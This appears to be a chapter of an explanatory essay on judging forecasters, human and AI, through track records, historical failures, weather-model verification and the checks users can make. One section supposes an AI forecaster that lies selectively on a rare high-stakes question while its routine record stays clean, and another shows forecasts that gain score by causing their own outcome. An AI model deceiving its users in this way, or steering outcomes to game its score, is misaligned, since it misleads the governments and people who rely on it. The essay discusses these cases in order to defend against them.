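*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines an expert as someone who can find things out. Suppose an event has either a 25% or a 75% chance, and an expert can run a $50 study that points to the right number three times in four. The buyer pays the forecaster $450. The forecaster then says whether "yes" or "no" is less likely and pays $1,000 if that outcome occurs. Someone who considers both numbers equally likely and can't run the study has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, and so expects to lose $50. An expert who starts with the same belief can run the study, reduce that chance to 37.5%,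 and expect to gain $25 after paying for the study.

This suits AI forecasters, which do much of their work by researching each question. But overconfident charlatans would still accept, because someone who felt sure the event's chance was 75% would expect to gain $200. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if every expert would accept a contract, some charlatan would too. They also prove that if experts can't learn anything new, a contract with a single forecaster can't screen out charlatans at all.

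### An accurate forecaster that misleads once

None of these tests deals with a forecaster that has real skill but misuses it. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 routine questions as well as it can, and a government then asks it whether a neighboring country will invade. The system estimates a 90% chance but reports 10%. Its owner might want the false answer, an attacker might have tampered with the system, or its training might have given it goals that nobody intended.

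The false answer worsens the system's expected Brier score on that question by 0.64, but its average over all 1,001 questions by only 0.0006. Even the worst possible answer could move the average by only about 0.001. If luck affected two forecasters as much as it did forecasters A and B, it would typically move the gap between their average scores by about 0.003 over that many questions.

The government also has to act before this answer is scored. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the system would deceive it on an important question. A system that deceives only on important questions would have answered the 1,000 routine ones exactly as an honest system would. So in Goldman's calculation, each accurate answer multiplies the odds of deception by 1, and the probability stays at 5% however long the record is. The record shows that the system can forecast well, but not whether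 it will when it has a reason not to.

If the invasion happens, the record may even protect the system, which can point out that it gave a 10% chance and that one in ten events with that forecast should happen. The deception can also be much smaller. If the government would mobilize at 30%, a system that believes the chance is 35% only has to say 25%. Such a lie adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. By the earlier formula, detecting a habit of such lies would take about 700 comparable questions, which is more than the number of possible invasions any government faces.

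People can exploit track records in a similar way. Foster and Vohra describe money managers who look good for long periods by hiding the risk of a rare but very large loss.

### Defenses against selective deception

A government could hide the important questions among routine ones. If the system couldn't tell which was which, it would have to mislead on half of all the questions to have a 50% chance of misleading on a particular one. If it moved each of those answers by 40 percentage points, its average Brier score would worsen by 0.08, for example from an excellent 0.10 to a mediocre 0.18.

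This works only if the forecaster can't tell the important questions from the routine ones. A request for hourly updates on troop movements is obviously important, so the routine questions would need the same urgency and detail. They would also have to resolve, or nobody could catch the false answers. Rare emergencies are the hardest to disguise because few similar events exist to use as decoys.

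A second defense is to use several independent forecasters. If three systems each had a 5% chance of misleading the government, and those chances were independent, all three would mislead it only one time in 8,000. The government could also use the median answer. If two honest systems gave 85% and 90% and the third gave 10%, the median would be 85%. But systems that share an underlying model might also share a hidden goal, so the chance that all three mislead the government could be close to 5%.

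A superhuman forecaster is harder to check against other forecasters, because they are less accurate. Users expect it to disagree with the others sometimes and be right, so they may mistake a deceptive answer for superior insight. The other forecasters can still limit the damage if they are nearly as good. If honest disagreements rarely exceed 15 percentage points, a gap of 80 points is a reason to investigate before acting.

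Users can also inspect the system's reasons. An auditor can check its sources and arithmetic but will find it harder to notice what the system has left out. A report on the invasion could describe the peace talks accurately and omit the fuel deliveries to the border. A second system told to find missing evidence might detect the omission if it had access to the same information.

Researchers could test these defenses by having a "red team" make an AI system as subtly misleading as possible on questions that resolve within months. Other people would then make their own forecasts with the system's help, and researchers would check whether these people noticed the deception. A parallel study with an honest system would show how accurate people can become with good advice.

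If the misled participants made terrible forecasts without noticing, users should assume that a deceptive system could do the same to them on similar questions. They should worry even more about questions decades ahead, where they have no outcomes to check the forecasts against. If the participants caught the deception, that would be encouraging but less conclusive, because a more capable system might deceive people more skillfully than the red team could.

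### Forecasts that cause what they predict

A forecaster can also do harm while its published probabilities come true. Suppose a sound bank has a 5% chance of a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. If a trusted forecaster publishes a much higher number, depositors will rush to withdraw before the others do. In this invented example, the chance of a run depends on the forecast:

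| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.250 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.010 |

Forecasting a 5% or a 99% chance that the bank will fail is correct once people have reacted to the forecast, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the 99% forecast, which destroys the bank, gets the better score because it makes the outcome more certain.

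Computer scientists call predictions that influence what they predict performative predictions. A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecast has no such influence. If an event's true chance is b and the forecaster publishes q, the expected Brier score is b(1 − b) + (q − b)². The forecaster can usually improve only the second term, by publishing b as the forecast. If the forecast affects b, the forecaster can also improve the first term by pushing the event's chance toward 0% or 100%.

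When a forecast influences the outcome, the Brier score can even reward a false forecast. Suppose a startup's chance of raising money is 30% plus half of whatever probability a famous forecaster publishes. The only correct forecast is 60%, because adding half of 60% to 30% gives 60%. Its expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 100%, the startup's chance rises to 80%. The forecast is 20 points too high, but its expected score improves to 0.20.

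Sometimes no published forecast can be right. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, the actual chance might be 10% after a high forecast and 90% after a low one. Any published forecast would then be at least 40 percentage points off.

An AI system might learn to influence outcomes without anyone intending it. If a developer trains it on the results of forecasts that people have read and acted on, the training rewards any forecast that made itself come true. Training on old questions avoids this, because a new forecast can't change a settled outcome.

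Another remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. The organizers could choose one forecast in ten by lottery, keep it sealed until the question resolves, and leave the other nine out of the score. The forecaster would then do best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which is 5% for the bank. It also wouldn't be penalized if it warned of an 80% chance that a dam would fail and engineers who read the forecast repaired the dam in time.

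However, users get no forecast for a tenth of their questions, and one of those might be about the dam. The record also grows ten times more slowly, so 750 scored forecasts would require 7,500 questions. The lottery also wouldn't stop a forecaster that wanted the bank to fail for some reason other than a better score, such as a bet against its shares.

Organizers could instead pay two forecasters according to the difference between their scores, as in Barreras and Riascos's contract. The term b(1 − b) is the same for both, so it cancels out, and neither forecaster gains just by making the outcome more certain. Suppose both forecasters say 60% for the startup, investors follow the average, and one forecaster switches to 100%. The average rises to 80%, which raises the startup's chance to 70%. The honest forecaster is now 10 points off and the other is 30 points off, so the forecaster who exaggerated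 loses money.

But competition can make a bank run more likely. If one alarming forecast is enough to start a run, a forecaster that publishes 99% will easily outscore a rival that said 5%. In that case it would be safer to give the forecasts only to the bank's regulator until the danger has passed. The regulator could arrange emergency loans without alarming the depositors, though it would then never learn whether the bank would have survived without the loans.

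## Forecasters that seemed reliable and were wrong

A forecaster can gain more trust than it deserves without meaning to cheat. Critics found the flaws in FiveThirtyNine within days, but other forecasters have kept people's trust until they failed on something important, even though someone could have found the problem beforehand.

### Croesus tests the oracles

Croesus ruled Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, in the sixth century BC. He feared the growing power of Persia and wanted advice from an oracle, a shrine where a priest or priestess answered questions on a god's behalf. Herodotus recorded the story about a century later. It may be mostly legend, but it is one of the oldest accounts of anyone testing forecasters.

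Croesus tested several oracles with a question whose answer only he knew. He sent envoys to ask them, on the hundredth day after leaving, what the king was doing, and to write down the replies. On that day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid. In the translation on Perseids, a website for ancient texts, the priestess at Delphi said she smelled "a strong-shelled tortoise" boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze below and above. Croesus concluded that Delphi was the only true oracle, though he later accepted a second one.

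Croesus's test was well designed in some ways. Every oracle got the same question at the same time, and nobody was likely to guess the answer. But it tested whether an oracle knew about something happening far away, while he wanted to know about the future.

Croesus then asked both oracles whether to attack Persia. Both answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. Croesus assumed they meant the Persian empire, but the one he destroyed was his own. According to Livius' *Herodotus, bk 1, logos 1*, the Persian king Cyrus followed him home after an inconclusive battle, defeated him and besieged his capital.

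Two oracles told Croesus that if he attacked Persia, he would destroy a great empire. A resolution rule, which states in advance what outcome would make a forecast right or wrong, would have exposed the problem before the war. An oracle that foresaw his victory and one that foresaw his defeat could both have given this answer, so it should not have changed his estimate of his chances. The second oracle's agreement didn't help, because it also left open whose empire would fall. If Croesus had asked whether he would still rule Lydia in two years, the oracles would have had to commit to an answer.

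The record was also incomplete, since according to the translation on Classical Wisdom, nobody reported what the other oracles had answered in the test. Delphi had made an earlier prediction that should have worried Croesus. In *Herodotus, Selections, Part I*, the priestess warns his ancestor Gyges, who had seized the throne, that vengeance will come in the fifth generation. Croesus was the fifth king of that line, but the Lydians had paid no attention to the warning. Herodotus names the Delphians as his source for another story, about Croesus's father. If they also supplied the story of the tortoise, the evidence for Delphi's best-known success came from the people who gained most from it.

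### The Literary Digest

The American magazine *The Literary Digest* predicted the winners of five presidential elections in a row, from 1916 to 1932, by mailing postcards and counting the replies. In 1936 it sent cards to about ten million people, and more than two million answered. The result, published days before the election and reproduced in History Matters' *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*, gave the Republican Alfred Landon 57% of the vote. President Franklin Roosevelt won 62% of the votes cast for the two men and carried all but two states.

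People trusted the poll because of its record and its size, but both were weaker evidence of accuracy than they seemed. Four of the five earlier elections were landslides, so picking the winner didn't require a very accurate poll. The large sample reduced only random error. With 2.3 million random replies, the standard error would have been about 0.03 percentage points, but the poll missed Roosevelt's share by 19 points. Another two million replies collected the same way would have made the poll look more precise without correcting that error.

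In *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, Lusinchi concludes that the poll was wrong mainly because Roosevelt's supporters were much less likely to send back the card. The usual explanation is that the Literary Digest took its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations, and that people with phones and cars were rich and voted Republican. But in a 1937 Gallup survey, voters who owned both a phone and a car had also favored Roosevelt.

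A modest difference in response rates can produce such an error. Suppose 55% of the people on the mailing list favored Roosevelt. If 19% of them and 31% of Landon's supporters had replied, the replies would have shown Landon ahead 57% to 43%, with an overall response rate of 24%, which is what the magazine got.

The magazine could have noticed this, because it had also asked people how they voted in 1932. It could have compared their answers with the official 1932 result and given more weight to the groups that had replied too rarely. Lohr and Brick made this correction in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win* (2017) and found that the poll would have picked the right winner, though its estimates would still have been far off.

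George Gallup, an outsider who was just starting his polling organization, caught the magazine's problem in time. He predicted its result in advance by surveying only 3,000 people. According to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, he expected its poll to give Roosevelt 44%, one point from the published figure. Gallup's own forecast, based on 50,000 people, had the right winner but put Roosevelt's share about six points too low. He became famous for beating the *Digest*, a weak baseline that year.

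### Iben Browning's earthquake

Iben Browning was a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology. He believed that strong tides in the Earth's crust, caused by the Moon and Sun, could trigger earthquakes. By 1990 he was giving a 50% chance of a major earthquake around December 3 near New Madrid, Missouri, where three enormous earthquakes had struck in 1811–12.

According to Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993), in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, the most influential supporter of Browning's forecast was David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and directed a university earthquake center in Missouri. Stewart didn't endorse the forecast outright, but he told reporters that "you can't ignore the batting record". Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”* quotes a Memphis newspaper that introduced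 Browning as a scientist who had "correctly predicted" the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989.

In October 1990 a group of experts published a review of that record.

| Claimed success | What the experts found |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes in San Fernando (1971) and Managua (1972) | No evidence that Browning predicted either one beforehand |
| Eruption of Mount St. Helens (1980) | Browning said six days earlier that it was likely within about a week, but the volcano was already active and geologists were warning of a major eruption |
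| Eruption of Nevado del Ruiz (November 1985) | It fell on one of Browning's "danger" dates, but the earliest known copy of the list is from December 1985, and it didn't name the volcano |
| San Francisco earthquake (1989) | A transcript shows that Browning predicted "several earthquakes around the world" of magnitude 6 or more, without naming a place |

About 110 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more occur each year. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one is about 60% in any three days and 88% in any week.

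The experts then tested all of Browning's dates instead of only the ones he mentioned. From January 1986 to September 1990 he had listed 16 dangerous dates. With three days added on either side of each date, his windows covered 112 of the 1,732 days. The world had 164 earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more in that time, so chance alone would put 164 × 112 ÷ 1,732 = 10.6 of them inside his windows. Twelve fell inside, and chance would produce 12 or more over a third of the time. Four volcanic eruptions fell inside his windows, compared with about eight expected by chance.

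Spence and colleagues put the probability of a magnitude 7 earthquake near New Madrid in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000. To raise that to 50%, Browning's evidence would have had to multiply the odds by about 60,000, but a record no better than chance multiplies them by about 1.

In response, Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance, schools closed in five states, and two states' National Guards held earthquake drills. On December 3, about 30 satellite and radio vans waited in New Madrid, a town of 3,300 people, but the predicted earthquake did not occur. A single miss can't refute a 50% forecast, but Stewart had also reported that Browning was "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere between 30° and 60° north around that time. From November 25 to December 10, no earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater struck anywhere on Earth.

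Experts carried out the check that would have caught Browning, but only six weeks before the forecast date, which was too late to change many minds. State emergency officials had asked for a review in May, but the federal council that evaluates earthquake predictions at first considered the forecast too unscientific to deserve one. By October the public had heard about Browning's successes for months, and a small earthquake in September had made the forecast seem more credible. Schools kept announcing closures after the review came out. Reporters could also have checked Stewart's record. In 1976 he had promoted a psychic's prediction of a great earthquake in North Carolina, which never came, but newspapers didn't report this until late October.

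### Google Flu Trends

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, counts how many doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive about two weeks late. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the current figure. Flu Trends estimated the present more than it predicted the future, but its users, like users of a forecast, had to decide whether to trust a number before the official one came out.

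The early record of Google Flu Trends looked excellent. When Google's engineers tested the system on a flu season they hadn't used to build it, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. But correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were always double the official figures would still have a correlation of 1.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and three colleagues, explains what went wrong. Google's engineers had sifted through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched just 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by coincidence, just as one of many bots can top a leaderboard by luck. The engineers removed some obvious ones, such as searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. But the system was still "part flu detector,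 part winter detector", and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

Google revised Flu Trends, its system for estimating flu levels from searches, in 2009, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In early 2013 it was predicting more than twice the official share of doctor visits. News stories about flu probably led some healthy people to search for symptoms, but Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine mattered more. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu, so a record from before the changes no longer described the system people were using.

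Comparing the system with a simple baseline would have exposed the problem much earlier. Lazer and colleagues built such a baseline from old CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern, and measured each method's average error in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and the season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

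Google Flu Trends had a 56% larger error than the baseline, which needed no search data. But adding Google's estimates to the baseline reduced the baseline's error by a quarter, so the searches did contain useful information. Similarly, the AI system that scored worse than the market still improved the market's forecast. Google's errors were also predictable, because an overestimate one week usually meant another the next. Google could have corrected them by comparing its estimates with each new CDC report. Outsiders could do less because Google never published the 45 search terms it used.

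### A hurricane model that earned trust

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is also hard for an outsider to judge by its reasoning. Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, while DeepMind's finds patterns in records of past weather. The National Weather Service says the US National Hurricane Center tested the new AI models with its partners before using them for decisions. The center then began consulting them alongside its usual models during the 2025 season.

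Every six hours during a storm, the center forecasts the storm's position up to five days ahead. After the season, it measures how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position. The table shows the average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 km each), from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
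|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| The center's official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| HCCA, a weighted combination of models | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| European model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| GFS, the main US global model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| No-skill baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| Number of forecasts compared | 170 | 103 | 59 |

Three days ahead, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of the GFS. Five days ahead, it had no advantage over the official forecast in the Atlantic but was 22% better in the eastern Pacific. It did less well at predicting storm strength, where it roughly equaled the official forecast in the Atlantic and did worse in the eastern Pacific, with a three-day wind speed error of 12.9 knots compared with the official forecast's 10.5.

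The comparison was fair in two ways. The center scored every model on the same storms at the same times. If a model's latest run wasn't ready when forecasters needed it, the center used an earlier run, adjusted to the storm's current position, so slow models had no advantage from newer data.

One season provides less evidence than the 103 three-day forecasts suggest. They covered no more than 11 named storms, because DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The official forecasters could also see DeepMind's predictions, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done without AI.

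Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures for a second season, through September 6, 2026. DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors, ahead of the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. This is stronger evidence than a win found by choosing the best of many models afterward, because people had already singled out DeepMind's model before the season began.

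The checkers had some ties to the developers. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the hurricane center and at a Colorado State University institute. The center's evaluation has four authors, one of whom works at that institute. But the 2026 figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and storm positions are hard to fake because satellites and several countries' weather services track the storms. Britain's Met Office, for example, checks its own model against positions from centers in Tokyo, Hawaii and Miami.

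### What weather has that most fields lack

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they make enough forecasts to learn from the results. In 2025 the U.S. National Hurricane Center issued 240 sets of track and strength forecasts for the Atlantic alone. It also gave 664 probabilities that a patch of disturbed weather there would become a storm. Its two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but when it gave a low probability of a storm forming within seven days, storms formed more often than it had forecast.

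Meteorologists also agree on how to measure an error, such as the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, while no such measure exists for how badly an expert misjudged a war. They also use an agreed baseline to account for how hard a season was to predict. By that standard, the center's forecasts of Atlantic storm strength five days ahead improved in 2025, even though their errors were 50% larger than their recent average. The storms were much harder to predict than usual, and the errors of the baseline, a simple formula based on past storms and the storm's recent behavior, were 90% larger. The center's errors were 46% smaller than the formula's, up from 32% smaller before.

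The National Hurricane Center publishes its forecasting record, including its failures. Its *Forecast Verification* page provides the individual errors of its official Atlantic forecasts back to 1970. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the center missed its own target in 2025, with an average two-day track error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52.

A forecaster of elections or wars can also keep a public archive and use a fixed baseline, but has fewer outcomes to check forecasts against than a weather forecaster does. Even in weather, DeepMind has earned trust mainly for predicting storm tracks over the next few days.

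### Famous failures are a selected sample

By the time the federal council took up Browning's earthquake prediction, it had received about 300 predictions since 1977 and had fully investigated only the few it considered scientifically valid. Most of the rest are forgotten. People remember forecasters who failed spectacularly, and rarely write about those who failed quietly or went on being right. Stories like these, or the missed forecasts of AI progress, show how trust can go wrong but not how often it does. A book about the four most dramatic failures would read the same whether 50 or 500 out of 1,000 forecasters with good records later failed badly.

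The right check is also easy to find once the failure is known. A critic in 1936 could have rejected the *Digest* poll because it counted only people who chose to reply, but the same objection applied to the five earlier polls that had picked the right winner. To find out whether a check is useful, a tester has to apply it to good forecasters too and count how many it wrongly rejects. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer and colleagues similarly stressed that not all big-data projects have the problems of Google Flu Trends.

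DeepMind's success is also a selected example, but in this case the other models' results are public. The hurricane center's table of Atlantic track errors covers 12 models and combinations of models, including the ones that did badly. Only DeepMind's beat the official forecast at three days ahead.

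## What ordinary users and institutions can check

Many people in Missouri trusted Iben Browning because of a few claimed successes. In experiments, people have paid for forecasts on even weaker evidence and have also abandoned good forecasters after seeing them make ordinary mistakes.

### How people judge forecasters

Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested whether people would buy predictions of something nobody can predict. They had 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin tosses. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer made each toss. Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one toss. Students could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting, or open it for free after the toss.

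The researchers had split the predictions between heads and tails, much as the stock swindler did with letters. About half the students therefore saw a correct first prediction, and 23 saw four correct ones in a row. The table leaves out the 55 students who bought the first prediction before they had any evidence.

| What the student had seen so far | Share who paid for the next prediction |
|---|---|
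| One correct prediction | 9% |
| Four correct predictions | 43% |
| Some correct and some wrong | 1–4% |
| Four wrong predictions | 17% |

In each round, between 72% and 89% of these buyers went on to bet as the envelope predicted.

Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore, and 36% paid after four correct predictions. Only 16% paid in a group that saw a diagram of how the researchers had divided up the predictions. When the money went to a charity instead, 90% gave it without the diagram and 45% with it. Only 44 students in the four groups saw four correct predictions, so each percentage is based on about 11 people. Still, the diagram seems to have helped more than knowing the coin was fair, probably because it drew attention to the other envelopes. A buyer who asks a company how many forecasts it has made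 is looking for the same information.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) found the opposite mistake. In one of its five experiments, 361 people used application data to estimate how well business students had done. They could earn a dollar for each accurate estimate out of ten, and chose beforehand whether to use their own estimates or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some people saw 15 practice estimates from the model, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither.

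The model's average error was 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for the people who competed with it in practice rounds. In another experiment, with 1,036 people, its error was about half theirs. Yet in all four experiments that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's estimates were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Most of those who had seen both sets of estimates had seen that the model's were more accurate. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen its estimates, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

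People lost confidence in the model when they saw it make errors, but their own larger errors reduced their confidence in themselves much less. A superhuman forecaster would face the same problem, since it would still often be wrong. People who judge it by a few memorable outcomes may trust it too much after a lucky run and too little after a normal miss.

### Checks that take a few minutes

A private user can check who keeps the forecaster's record, how many forecasts and what kinds of questions it covers, what baseline the forecaster beat, and which version earned the score. FutureSearch is a useful test case for these checks. Its system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040.

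Users can check who keeps a forecaster's record. FutureSearch publishes a backtest that it built and ran itself, in which its agents searched a fixed collection of web pages to forecast 2,386 resolved questions. Anyone can download the questions. The company also reports results from public leaderboards and real markets. Users can check these more reliably on the organizers' own sites, because the organizers have less reason to leave out FutureSearch's bad results.

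**How many forecasts are there, and how many are still open?** A backtest has no open questions, so a user should ask how many versions FutureSearch tried before choosing which to advertise. For live forecasts, a user can compare the number still open with the number that should be. See-Market's *A market-prediction service with a publicly-verified accuracy record* (2026) advertises an AI that predicts every day whether each of 15 markets will rise or fall, and grades each call after five trading days. By June 23 it had made 264 calls and graded 138 of them. At 15 calls a day, between 75 and 90 should still have been ungraded, but 126 were. There may be an innocent reason for the other 36 to 51, but a customer should ask about them.

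Users can check whether a forecaster beat a simpler method, and by how much. See-Market's AI was right 59% of the time, compared with 58% for a simpler quantitative method. Over the AI's 138 calls, luck alone typically moves the hit rate by about four points, and by more if the markets rise and fall together. The simpler method had 180 graded calls, so the two percentages don't cover the same set.

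FutureSearch's best agent had a Brier score of 0.112 on the yes/no questions in its backtest. How good that is depends on the share of those questions that resolved Yes, which a user can find by downloading the questions and counting. If 13% resolved Yes, forecasting 13% on every question would have scored 0.113. If half did, 0.112 would be impressive. The share varies a lot between contests. In one earlier Metaculus bot tournament, only 20% of the yes/no questions resolved Yes.

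Some developers make it easy to compare a model's score with that of a constant guess. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting startup Mantic, reports that extra training raised a model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better). It also reports that predicting 18.8% on every question would have scored 22.3, so almost half of the final score required no knowledge of the individual questions.

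**Is the tested version the one on sale?** The agent at the top of FutureSearch's table is called "FutureSearch SOTA" (state of the art). A customer can't tell from that name whether an $8 forecast comes from the same agent with the same settings. A company can also replace the system behind a brand without changing the name. This matters because Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, expects people to trust AI forecasters partly because they are standard, branded products, whereas most human superforecasters are unknown.

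**Does the record cover this kind of question?** FutureSearch's software filters for prediction markets on subjects such as elections, geopolitics, policy and economics, where the company thinks research gives it an edge in trading. Profits from those markets would be weak evidence that it can forecast vaccines for the common cold, and even weaker evidence that it can forecast events in 2040. The 7% is best treated as a well-researched opinion with little track record behind it.

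Users should make this last check before they see the answer. Alexander's allies were spending money and effort to bring about a US–China treaty to slow down AI. When he asked FutureSearch and Preseen about the treaty, they put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and admitted this was "a bad look". He may be right, but he had been happy with their answers about colds in 2040, which is also an unusual long-range question.

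### What an institution can add

A bank or a ministry can run its own trial of the forecaster. It writes questions like the ones it faces, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome, and keeps them secret until it wants the forecasts. The supplier can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen, and it can't leave out its misses because the institution has the full list.

The institution's staff should answer the same questions before they see the AI's forecasts. The institution can then score the staff, the AI, and the average of the two. As with Google Flu Trends, a system that is less accurate than the existing method may still improve it when the two are combined. Keeping the staff involved also preserves a benefit that the institution would lose if it only bought forecasts. Harford says that planning for possible futures makes experts and decision-makers think them through together.

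At 20 questions a month, the trial would have 240 questions after a year. If luck affected the comparison as much as it did for forecasters A and B, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.018 in Brier score. It could show that a system was much worse than the staff but couldn't confirm a narrow lead. Asking three suppliers all 240 questions would cost $5,760 if each charged FutureSearch's $8 per question. Alexander estimates that hiring human superforecasters for a single question like the one about colds would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

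The institution should also decide beforehand what result would end the trial, or managers may cancel it after one embarrassing miss. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. An institution that lets its staff do this should save both the original and the adjusted forecasts to see whether the changes help.

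Banks have procedures for relying on models that few of their managers could build. The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank normally validates a model before using it. Specialists examine the design and data, compare the model's output with what happened, and continue to monitor it. If the bank urgently needs the model before it is validated, it can limit the model's uses or monitor it more closely.

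The regulators call the central idea "effective challenge". The people who examine a model need the expertise to find its faults, the independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. This also applies to purchased models, whose suppliers may keep the code and data secret. The bank should still learn how such a model works and compare its results with real outcomes. The regulators also warn that a sound model can be very risky if people use it for the wrong purpose.

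The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a forecaster built on ChatGPT or Claude. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to request information about such models. A bank could still follow the same steps, but it would have to validate the forecaster again whenever the underlying model changed.

Using several suppliers reduces errors only if their errors differ. If two systems are typically off by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 7. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average is still typically off by about 9.7. The institution can estimate this correlation from its trial.

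### How much proof a decision needs

Suppose protecting against an event costs C and prevents a loss of L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so it pays to act when p is greater than C ÷ L (the cost-loss rule).

Imagine a retailer that sends 1,000 shipments a year through ports where workers may strike. Rerouting a shipment costs $1,000, and a strike would cost $10,000 per shipment, so the retailer should reroute when the chance of a strike is above 10%. Two invented forecasters, Dana and Eli, offer their services:

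| Shipments | True chance of a strike | Dana's forecast | Eli's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| 400 | 16% | 8% | 16% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Dana has the better expected Brier score, 0.104 against Eli's 0.119, because Eli can't tell the 20% risks from the 80% ones. But the retailer should reroute shipments at both of those risk levels anyway. It needs a forecaster who can tell 4% risks from 16% ones, which only Eli can do.

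If the retailer follows Dana, it reroutes 200 shipments for $200,000 and loses $800,000 to strikes on the others, for a total of $1 million. If it follows Eli, it reroutes 600 shipments for $600,000 and loses $160,000, for a total of $760,000. Rerouting every shipment without any forecasts would also cost $1 million, so Dana's forecasts save the retailer no money.

Dana would be the better choice for a retailer that pays $5,000 to reroute a shipment and so should reroute only when the forecast probability is above 50%. The retailer's total cost would be $1.5 million with Dana and $1.8 million with Eli.

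A calibration chart wouldn't have revealed Dana's weakness, because strikes hit 10% of the shipments to which Dana gave an 8% risk, an error of only two points. The retailer should ask for all the forecasts between, say, 3% and 20%, and check whether the events with higher forecasts happened more often. Even a long record may contain few forecasts in this range, which makes luck matter a lot. If 100 events each have a 10% chance, anywhere from 4 to 16 of them could easily happen.

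Some decisions need much less proof. If a forecaster puts the chance of a strike at 60%, the first retailer should reroute even if the true chance is only 15%. Other decisions need more proof than any track record can provide. If a 0.1% chance of a disaster is enough to justify preparing for it, a government would need thousands of comparable forecasts to check that number, and no comparable forecasts exist for a world war or a global pandemic.

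### Who checks the checkers?

Most private users will rely on tests run by others, such as Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute. A skeptic could object that people who can't judge a forecaster can't judge a statistician either, so they are just taking the verifier's word instead of the seller's.

A verifier is easier to check than a forecaster, because other people can repeat its work if the data are public. If five critics work independently and each has a 40% chance of finding and publishing a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is about 92%. If the verifier keeps its data secret, the critics may have no chance of finding the mistake.

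Rivals make good critics because they have a reason to look for mistakes. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity between AI and human forecasters, Good Judgment soon objected, and Dominus later recalculated some scores. Metaculus, which uses a different method, also found only a small gap between bots and professionals. A layperson can give some weight to the agreement between the Institute and Metaculus without following the statistics, because a flaw in one method would probably not have affected the other.

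However, the two verifiers are not fully independent, since they have shared a major donor and some questions. All the verifiers could also share a blind spot, for example if they mostly test short-range questions.

Banks have internal auditors check whether validators do their job properly, without repeating all their work. Public forecasting has no such auditor. The closest a layperson can come is to search for criticism of a verifier and see how the verifier responded. A verifier that publishes its data and corrects its mistakes deserves more trust than one nobody has examined. If a seller describes its own record as "publicly-verified", as See-Market does, the user should ask which outsider has checked it.
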